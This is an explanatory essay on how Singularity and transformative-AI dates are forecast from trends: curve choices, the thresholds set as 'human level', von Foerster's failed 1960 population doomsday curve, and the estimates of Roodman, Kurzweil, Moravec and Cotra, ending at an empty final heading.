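# Forecasting the Singularity from AI Trends: Model Size, Capability Curves and Why the Dates Are Fragile

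## How a trend becomes a date for the Singularity

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical point after which machines drive change so fast that earlier models of the world no longer apply. Most writers tie it to artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability and can design its own successors. People have predicted dates for it since the 1960s, and several well-known forecasts put it, or the AI that would cause it, around the late 2020s. Many of these dates come from extending the curve of a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, and reading off the year when it crosses a line labelled "human level". That year is less precise than it looks, because it depends on choices that can't be made from the data alone.

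### What people mean by "Singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because its value goes to infinity. John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, seems to have been the first to apply the word to history, though only in conversation. Ulam (1958) recalled, in his obituary *John von Neumann*, a discussion with his friend about how technology was changing people's lives faster and faster. The trend seemed to lead to "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's account doesn't include a date, a mechanism or intelligent machines.

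The mechanism comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter on the history of the idea, he had written in 1962 that a computer able to design a better computer was likely by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

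Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction novelist, applied the name "Singularity" to the mechanism and used a hardware trend to date it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, "based largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if engineers could not automate the growing complexity of hardware design, performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never start. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) still made the scenario depend on exponential hardware growth lasting long enough to create humanity's successors.

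Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who popularized the word, uses it for something more gradual. He expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and places the Singularity in 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Both dates rest on a comparison between computing power and the brain, and on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology grows exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next.

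The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these usages into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), an event horizon past which nobody can predict (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). He argued that the modest versions support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending today's hardware trend through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both Vinge, for whom that period is unpredictable, and Good, for whom progress should outpace the old trend once machines do the research. On either view, a trend from before smarter-than-human AI can at most date the approach to the Singularity.

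Two related terms add to the confusion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One could arrive without the other, since an AGI that was too expensive to run might change society very little, while a set of narrower systems that automated scientific research might change it a great deal. Neither would have to produce a Singularity, which requires change too fast for people to follow using existing models.

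By 2026 several industry leaders were using the word "singularity" to describe the present. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, collected such statements made up to July: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said it had arrived. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had claimed only that AGI had, in effect, been achieved. Shivam read Altman's remark as a claim about a word rather than a new capability, and noted that Altman's own 2025 essay had described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, published a speech to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) and wrote that the early stages were evident. Most of these statements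 define the singularity too loosely to serve as forecasts that anyone can check.

### The four steps

A trend-based forecast of the Singularity, or of transformative AI, goes through four steps, though forecasters do not always spell them out.

1. Choose a measured series. It might be training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model), the count of a model's adjustable numbers, scores on a test, or the length of the tasks that AI can complete.
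2. Choose a curve and fit it to the series.
3. Choose the value of the series that will count as "human level".
4. Argue that crossing this threshold transforms the world.

The shape of a curve can depend on the units used. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating scale. Because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so a forecaster needs a reason to prefer one, and Ord finds little discussion in the field of which measures of AI progress are the natural ones.

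The fourth step differs from the others because curve fitting cannot establish it. Writers usually support it with Good's argument, which recent work has broken into parts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI: better software, better chip technology, and more chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and will probably be automated first. Chip production has the longest delays because it requires new factories. How quickly the world changes after the threshold depends on which of these loops AI can run and how strong each one is, and a graph of past progress may contain no information about either.

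### From doubling time to date

For a quantity that doubles in a constant time, the first three steps reduce to one line:

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold / current value)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the current value. A threshold eight times the current value is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Multiplying the number of doublings by the length of one doubling gives the time until the trend reaches the threshold.

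In an invented example, an AI system scores 1 on an index today, its score has been doubling every six months, and a forecaster sets human level at 1,000. Since log2(1,000) is about 10, the system needs about ten doublings, which would take about five years at that rate. The table shows the wait under other assumptions.

| Doubling time | Threshold 100 | Threshold 1,000 | Threshold 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
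| 4 months | 2.2 years | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 12 months | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |

Changing the doubling time by a given factor moves the date much more than changing the threshold by the same factor. If the doubling time is twelve months rather than six, the wait grows from five years to ten, whereas a threshold twice as high adds only one doubling, or six months. The threshold would have to rise from a thousand to a million to cause the same five-year delay. Forecasters who accept the same fast trend can therefore disagree about what human level means and still predict dates within a few years of each other.

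The choice of threshold can still move the date by decades. Several years of data may determine the doubling time to within a factor of two, but estimates of the threshold can differ by many powers of ten. Vinge reported one such disagreement from a 1992 workshop. Some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing speed doubled every eighteen months from 1992, a common reading of the hardware trend at the time, computers would match the brain's computing power in about 2007 for the smaller gap and about 2042 for the larger.

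### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves

The formula holds only for exponential growth, in which a quantity A increases at a rate proportional to its current level, so dA/dt = kA, where t is time and k is a constant. Every doubling then takes the same time. Forecasters also use two other curves, which can give very different dates from the same starting point.

Growth is hyperbolic when dA/dt = kA^r with r greater than 1, so that the rate rises more than in proportion to the level. Each doubling is then shorter than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord describes a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI systems take over the job of improving computer chips. Whenever chip speed doubles, the systems also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third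 six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. An exponential with a constant two-year doubling time would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Solomonoff's curve gets there just before the end of year four and reaches a millionfold at almost the same moment, so the choice of threshold hardly affects the date.

This vertical line on the graph is the mathematical singularity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses it to define the technological singularity, on the grounds that it is less ambiguous than the alternatives. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and even Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The more common view is that a hyperbola may fit the data for a while and then stop fitting.

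Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept climbing that way, the quantity would outgrow every exponential but stay finite on every date. He also shows that if each round of AI improving AI takes some minimum time, however short, a true singularity is impossible no matter how much each round achieves. Shrinking doubling times are therefore weak evidence that growth is hyperbolic.

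Logistic growth has a ceiling, K. The equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K). While A is small compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and the curve behaves like an exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket falls towards zero and growth stops, which gives the curve its S shape. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) lists examples of what researchers have modelled this way, including bacteria, epidemics, the spread of canals and railways, and the density of Intel's chips.

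The next table compares an exponential that doubles every year with a logistic curve that has the same starting value, the same k and a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

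After six years and a sixtyfold increase, the curves differ by about 6%. Ordinary measurement error could easily hide a gap of that size, so both curves would fit those six years of data well. But the exponential reaches a threshold of 900 after 9.8 years and the logistic after 13.1, and the logistic never reaches any threshold above 1,000. Early data cannot show where the ceiling is, because the slowdown depends on how much of the way to the ceiling the quantity has already come, and early on that fraction is tiny. A forecaster who picks the exponential is in effect assuming that the ceiling lies well above the threshold. That assumption may be reasonable, but the support for it has to come from knowledge of what drives the trend.

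A trend can level off because of how progress is measured, even while the technology keeps improving. A test score, for example, cannot pass 100%. Other measures can rise without limit. Ord points out that the average time a machine runs between failures goes to infinity as its reliability approaches 100%, so the same improvement levels off on a graph of reliability but shoots up on a graph of time between failures.

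### The argument that progress outpaces expectations

Alongside the curves, AI forecasts use an argument that doesn't depend on any particular data series or threshold. It rests on an old claim that our intuitions about change are linear, so we expect about as much change as we have seen in our own lifetimes. Yudkowsky gives this claim as the core of the accelerating-change school. Kurzweil likewise holds that even people who have seen the pace of change increase still assume that the most recent rate will continue.

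- Premise 1: AI systems have repeatedly reached milestones earlier than forecasters expected.
- Premise 2: These errors share a cause, which is that forecasters project the recent pace of change forward while actual progress compounds.
- Premise 3: The same cause still affects current forecasts of transformative AI.
- Conclusion: Transformative AI will probably arrive earlier than current forecasts indicate, and forecasters should move their dates forward.

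The conclusion gives only the direction in which a forecast should be corrected. To get a date, anyone who accepts it also needs a starting forecast and an estimate of how large the correction should be.

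## The 1960 forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026

One well-known hyperbolic forecast has already passed its date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois who worked on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. The paper relies on a feedback much like the one in Good's intelligence explosion. The forecast is a fairly clean test of the method because people are far easier to count than intelligence is to measure.

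### Why the equation reaches infinity

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, which produces the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that humans are different because they can communicate. People who form coalitions act less like rivals and more like a single player in a game against nature, so a large population might protect and feed itself better than a small one. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with population size.

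In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to the population N, so dN/dt = aN², where a is a constant. The inverse, 1/N, then falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. As in Solomonoff's model of chip progress, each doubling takes half of the time remaining until that date.

To find the date, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve by least squares, the method that minimises the squared gaps between curve and data:

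N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year, and the exponent of 0.99 is close enough to 1 for the simple case to apply. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The authors gave the date an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was von Foerster's birthday. The year may also have been partly a judgement. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, finds it unclear how anyone fitted such an equation when calculations were done with slide rules, and thinks the authors most likely chose the date informally and then fitted the other numbers around it.

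The authors thought the extrapolation was safe. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and they had to extend the data by only 4%. But that 4% is a share of calendar time, during which the predicted population rose from about three billion to infinity.

### The record

The table compares the formula's population figures with United Nations estimates of the actual population, both in billions. The last column is the yearly growth rate that the formula implies, 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

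| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

The formula predicted population well for about three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), considers it more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts, and dates its decline to about 1993. Until then it underestimated the population. A bibliography on Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. The formula then quickly overshot, because most of a hyperbola's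 rise comes near the end. It gives about two trillion people for 13 October 2026, when DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the actual population at around 8.3 billion.

Population growth fell below the formula's prediction long before total population did. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula predicted only 1.7%. The actual rate then fell while the predicted rate kept rising. Between 1975 and 2000, the formula predicted average growth of 2.6% a year, but actual growth averaged about 1.7%. The post-war surge had put the total above the formula's curve, and the slowdown didn't close that gap until the mid-1990s. For some two decades, a forecaster who checked only the totals would have wrongly thought the forecast was on track.

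### Why it failed

Biology would have stopped the hyperbola eventually, since the formula put the population's doubling time at nine months, the length of a pregnancy, by May 2025. Growth actually slowed much earlier, for other reasons. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a *New York Post* article, attributes the population surge to better medicine, hygiene and food production, which kept more children alive. As mortality improved, families had fewer children, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. Death rates fell before birth rates did, and the population grew unusually fast in between. Von Foerster and his co-authors, writing during that interval, noted that the gap between births and deaths was "widening every minute". Their equation required the gap to keep widening until 13 November 2026.

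The temporary surge can't be the whole explanation, because the hyperbola fits much more than the mid-twentieth century. Yakovenko refitted it with data up to 2023 and found that it describes the population well from 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030. He links the start of this hyperbolic growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His curve for the period before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years. This evidence suggests that the pattern of population growth changed around 1700 and again around 2000, and that the second change could not be foreseen from the curve's good fit over the previous three centuries.

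The data also fixed the date less firmly than the margin of 5.5 years suggests. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, using figures up to 2000, tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got similar exponents, between 0.88 and 1.14. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* gives another reasonable fit, with doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. Yakovenko's replacement curve, which has a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of a singularity, may also prove wrong. The population DeGeurin gives is already higher than that peak, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

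The 1960 paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and estimated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or slightly more than two children per family. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the world birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

Some forecasts fail because people act on them. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer led governments to limit pollution, and epidemic models led to lockdowns that prevented the worst outcomes the models had predicted. It is less clear that the 1960 population forecast failed this way. If contraception and city life account for most of the fall in births, couples were mainly responding to their own circumstances, and the warning deserves little credit. Whether or not the warning had an effect, the forecast failed because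 its equation had no term for people changing their behaviour.

### Whether the authors meant it

As the date approached, *Science* published a reflection by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) writes that Birchenall's piece does justice to the 1960 paper's modelling, successes and eventual failure but misses its humour. Rocha knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him. According to Rocha, von Foerster never believed in the 2026 date, expected limits to set in, and wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves. Rocha adds that von Foerster also wanted people to curb population growth before finite resources limited it.

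Much in the paper supports Rocha. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing. The authors run the curve backwards to a hypothetical "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, and regret that emigrants into space can't have a re-entry permit. But they also wrote that a control mechanism would be "extraordinarily difficult" to establish, so they can't have taken it for granted. In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* called the equations "earnest and scholarly". According to Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026), the authors defended their mathematics with spirit when critics called the work absurd. They most likely meant the day as a joke but the curve seriously, in which case it is fair to judge the curve by its record.

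### How far the comparison with AI holds

When the date came, some writers mentioned it alongside warnings about AI. Ámbito's *Las predicciones apocalípticas tienen valor, incluso cuando se equivocan* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from *The Economist*, reports on a conference held in Vienna for the occasion, where superintelligent computers were on the agenda. The article presents von Foerster's curve as a singularity, then discusses the AI singularity, which the heads of AI companies say is getting closer. It doesn't compare the dates or the methods behind them.

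The comparison holds best for the feedback loop that the 1960 paper shares with Good's argument. Such a loop runs only as fast as its slowest part, which for population turned out to be the number of children parents wanted.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the two singularities are connected. He thinks technological growth depended on population growth, because more people meant more researchers, and that the slowdown in population growth in the 1960s cancelled the singularity von Foerster's equation predicted. AI might revive it by turning money into researchers without waiting for children to grow up. If Alexander is right, falling birth rates are poor evidence against an AI singularity, because AI could add researchers without population growth. Limits on chip factories and electricity could still delay it.

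Unlike von Foerster's forecast, most AI forecasts extend an exponential to a finite threshold, and the trend could cross that threshold and level off the following year. Some, such as the AI 2027 scenario, assume that doublings get shorter. Forum writers have argued over whether a hyperbola fits the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* argues that it does, and the reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than…*, argues that the first post contains a serious error. Von Foerster's curve failed within a lifetime even though he had two thousand years of estimates, and METR's measurements cover only a few years.

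### Roodman's fit to world output

World economic growth has slowed less than population growth. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined whether output still followed the accelerating pattern. His main series runs from 10,000 BCE, when he estimates world output was $1.6 billion a year (four million people living on $400 each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. All amounts are in 1990 dollars.

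His model keeps von Foerster's feedback and adds chance. In simplified form, for output y:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

The constant s sets the scale, δ is steady depreciation or appreciation, and B is the strength of the feedback. Without the other two terms, growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. Von Foerster's equation has a B of about 1. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so doubling output raises the first term by about 46%.

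The shocks let Roodman simulate alternative histories. In one, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by the year 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019, the fitted model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that the economy never explodes. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable.

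As Roodman notes, that range does not account for doubt about whether the equation is right. A commenter on the forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* objected that infinity follows almost at once from assuming that growth rises with size. The objection is partly fair. Roodman estimated B from the data, but he used a single value for all twelve thousand years, which could hardly reflect a recent weakening of the feedback. One of his own checks suggests such a weakening. When he compared each data point with the model's prediction from earlier points, growth was surprisingly fast in 1820, 1870 and 1913 and surprisingly slow at all four points since 1990. Population departed from its hyperbola in much the same way, with the growth rate faltering first.

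Economic theory gives the model some support. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Investment then doubles every input. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to invest, each input grows from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy spends on it.

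Roodman interprets the result of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that long-run growth is unstable. He notes that a true infinity is impossible because innovations take time to spread. Output might shoot up, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, a simulated explosion in output turned into a crash.

### The Tuesday in 2034

In early 2026 a widely shared blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, applied the hyperbola to AI directly. Its author used five series:

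- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code that AI writes, from figures for the coding assistant Copilot
- the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour over the previous twelve months

The author fitted y = k/(T − t) + c to each series, where T is the date of the singularity. Fitting all five with a shared T didn't work, because a hyperbola with a very distant T is almost a straight line, and straight lines suited most of the data. The best date was therefore always the last one in the range searched. The author then searched each series separately for a date that fitted better than the dates on either side of it. Only the series for papers on emergence had one, a Tuesday in 2034.

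The author admits that little supports this date. Without the emergence papers, there would be no date. The Copilot series has only two data points, so a curve with two adjustable numbers fits it exactly, whatever T is. When a reader found mistakes in three MMLU scores, the author corrected them and the date stayed the same to the millisecond. The author calls the project "unhinged" and says the date marks when the present trend must break, either because something new happens or because the excitement levels off.

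The post also claims, more seriously, that machines are improving at a constant rate while human attention to them accelerates towards a social crisis that has already begun. The fits don't support the claim of a constant rate. The author took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they couldn't have followed a hyperbola to infinity however fast the models improved. The number of papers about emergence depends on what researchers find interesting and what they choose to call it. The same procedure could produce a singularity date for any subject attracting a burst of publications.

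## Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045: computing power compared with the brain

Kurzweil's forecasts also rely on a curve steeper than an exponential. Unlike von Foerster's, his curve never becomes infinite, so it can't supply a date by itself, and Kurzweil takes his dates from a comparison with the human brain. He estimates how many calculations a brain performs each second, then works out when a fixed sum of money will buy that much computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already used this method to forecast when human-like machines would arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI.

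### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presented his law as a general rule about progress, but his dates depend on a single series, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation. His Scientific American article *Merging of Mind and Machine* gives the doubling time as three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year at the time of writing.

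Kurzweil explains the acceleration in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. That gives an ordinary exponential. He then adds that the resources people devote to computing are growing exponentially as well:

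dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W

Here c and k are constants. The growth rate, c·e^(kt), now rises exponentially, so W follows an exponential of an exponential. Kurzweil thinks his assumptions are conservative, because separate inventions multiply one another's effects. But the equation does not account for improvements becoming harder to find.

He fitted a curve of this kind to twentieth-century machines, with S as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

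log10(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The table shows what the formula implies for several years.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 8 months |
| 2049 | 10^26.2 | 8 months |

Kurzweil also supports the wider law with a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between events keep shrinking. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled some of the data, objected that such milestones are chosen subjectively and that Kurzweil mistook the early part of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil answered by plotting lists by many authors, which show the same pattern. This shows that he didn't pick the events himself, but all the authors may share a bias towards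 recent events, which people remember in more detail. The pattern also depends on accidents. A meteor impact could have delayed human evolution by millions of years, and it is hard to see what law would have made up the time. None of this affects the computer series, which Kurzweil could have extrapolated without the milestones.

### The arithmetic behind 2045

Kurzweil puts the brain at 10^16 calculations per second, which he thinks is enough to reproduce what each of its regions does. The rest of the calculation is short:

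1. Ten billion people, at 10^16 calculations per second each, make 10^26 for the whole of humanity.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second.
3. The world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing, which is 10^9 times $1,000.
4. Each year's new computers will therefore perform 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains together.

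Kurzweil sets the Singularity at 2045 because he considers a billionfold expansion profound enough to deserve the name. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, finds no clear reason for this threshold. By Kurzweil's own figures, the computers produced in a single year will match all human brains in the early 2030s, and he doesn't explain why that wouldn't transform the world. Using that point as the threshold would make the Singularity more than a decade earlier. AI Impacts also notes that he counts the computers made in one year when he needs the total in use, although this matters little if computers last only a few years.

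For the second step, the formula in Kurzweil's appendix gives about 2.4 × 10^24 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045. That is about a fortieth of the 10^26 required, which the appendix does not expect until around 2049. The book's main text requires an even faster rise, from 10^17 in the early 2030s to 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That is thirty doublings in about fourteen years, or one every six months. At the one-year doubling time Kurzweil reported in 2005, they would take until about 2061. He suggested that specialised chips and spare computers on the internet might provide 10^20 by the early 2030s, which would leave only twenty doublings, but reaching 10^26 by 2045 would still require progress to keep speeding up.

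### What the 2029 date rests on

Kurzweil predicted, and bet, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge holding a typed conversation couldn't tell it from a person. He expected hardware with the computing power of one brain to cost about $1,000 by around 2020, and he allowed roughly another decade for the software.

Critics have long replied that a fast computer isn't intelligent without the right program, and Kurzweil agrees. In Edge's interview *The Singularity*, he described the hardware forecast as widely accepted and the software as the controversial part. He argued that the software would come from neuroscientists reverse-engineering the brain. According to AI Impacts, he pointed out that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, and he expected working models of the brain to follow closely.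 AI Impacts objects that he never compared the pace of software with that of hardware or measured it in years, so it is unclear whether the software would arrive in time. Better scans may also leave scientists with more data than they can interpret.

Developers built chatbots that hold convincing conversations by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without needing a working model of the brain. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but largely wrong about how the software would be made.

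Kurzweil has kept both dates. He published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) still gives 2029 and 2045 as his forecasts.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power more directly. He began with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. As a check, he noted that the chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a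 similar fraction of his brain's power to chess.

Moravec thought the biggest supercomputers would be powerful enough within ten years. But he based his date on price, because he expected nobody to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when real humans were so cheap. Human-like machines would make economic sense when the computers used as their brains cost about $1,000. Personal computers had just passed 100 million instructions per second and needed to become a million times faster, which would take twenty doublings. At twelve to eighteen months per doubling, they would reach that speed between 2017 and 2027, and Moravec predicted the 2020s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had also estimated that this hardware was about forty years away.

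Kurzweil's preferred estimate of the brain's computing power is a hundred times Moravec's. He also calculated that simulating the important details of every neuron would take 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times his preferred figure. But his curve is so steep that this 100,000-fold range moves the date when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing power by only about fifteen years. The formula gives 2017 for Moravec's estimate, 2023 for Kurzweil's preferred one and 2031 or 2032 for the highest.

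Moravec's assumption about how much anyone would spend on an AI system has proved less accurate than his estimate of the brain's computing power. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes a "long stall" between 1960 and 1990, when computers became far cheaper but the money for each AI project fell just as fast. Projects moved from $10 million supercomputers to $10,000 workstations, and typical AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second. In the 2010s and 2020s, companies instead spent far more on single AI systems than Moravec had expected. The price of computing is therefore a poor guide to how much computing AI developers use.

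### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra took spending into account by asking when a project could afford the computing needed to train a "transformative model", a single model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. Moravec and Kurzweil had compared the speed of a running machine with the speed of a brain, whereas Cotra compared the total operations (FLOP) used to train a model with the total that went into producing a capable human mind.

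People disagree about what should count as the brain's training, so she used six "anchors". The table gives each anchor's median requirement with 2020 methods and the weight she assigned it, as reported in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-like network on tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
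| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks of up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks of up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked almost at once, but it might take months to tell whether a decision was good when a model is learning to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with about as much brainpower as a nematode worm.

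To turn the anchors into dates, Cotra gave each one a spread of possible values instead of a single number. The probability that training is affordable by year y is then a weighted sum:

P(y) = Σ wᵢ × P(Cᵢ ≤ Aᵢ(y))

Here wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, Cᵢ is the computing it requires, and Aᵢ(y) is the computing that a project could afford in that year, after adjusting for better algorithms. She assumed that:

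- algorithms would halve the computing needed for a task every two to three years
- the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall
- spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP

The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra gave her median as 2050.

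Her price assumption conflicts with Kurzweil's 2045 date. She assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, while Kurzweil's formula has it doubling in less than a year by 2020. If $1,000 bought 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, as in Kurzweil's formula, a doubling every 2.5 years would raise that to 10^26 in about 2106. If prices levelled off after a millionfold fall, $1,000 would never buy that much.

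### Matching the brain without human-level AI

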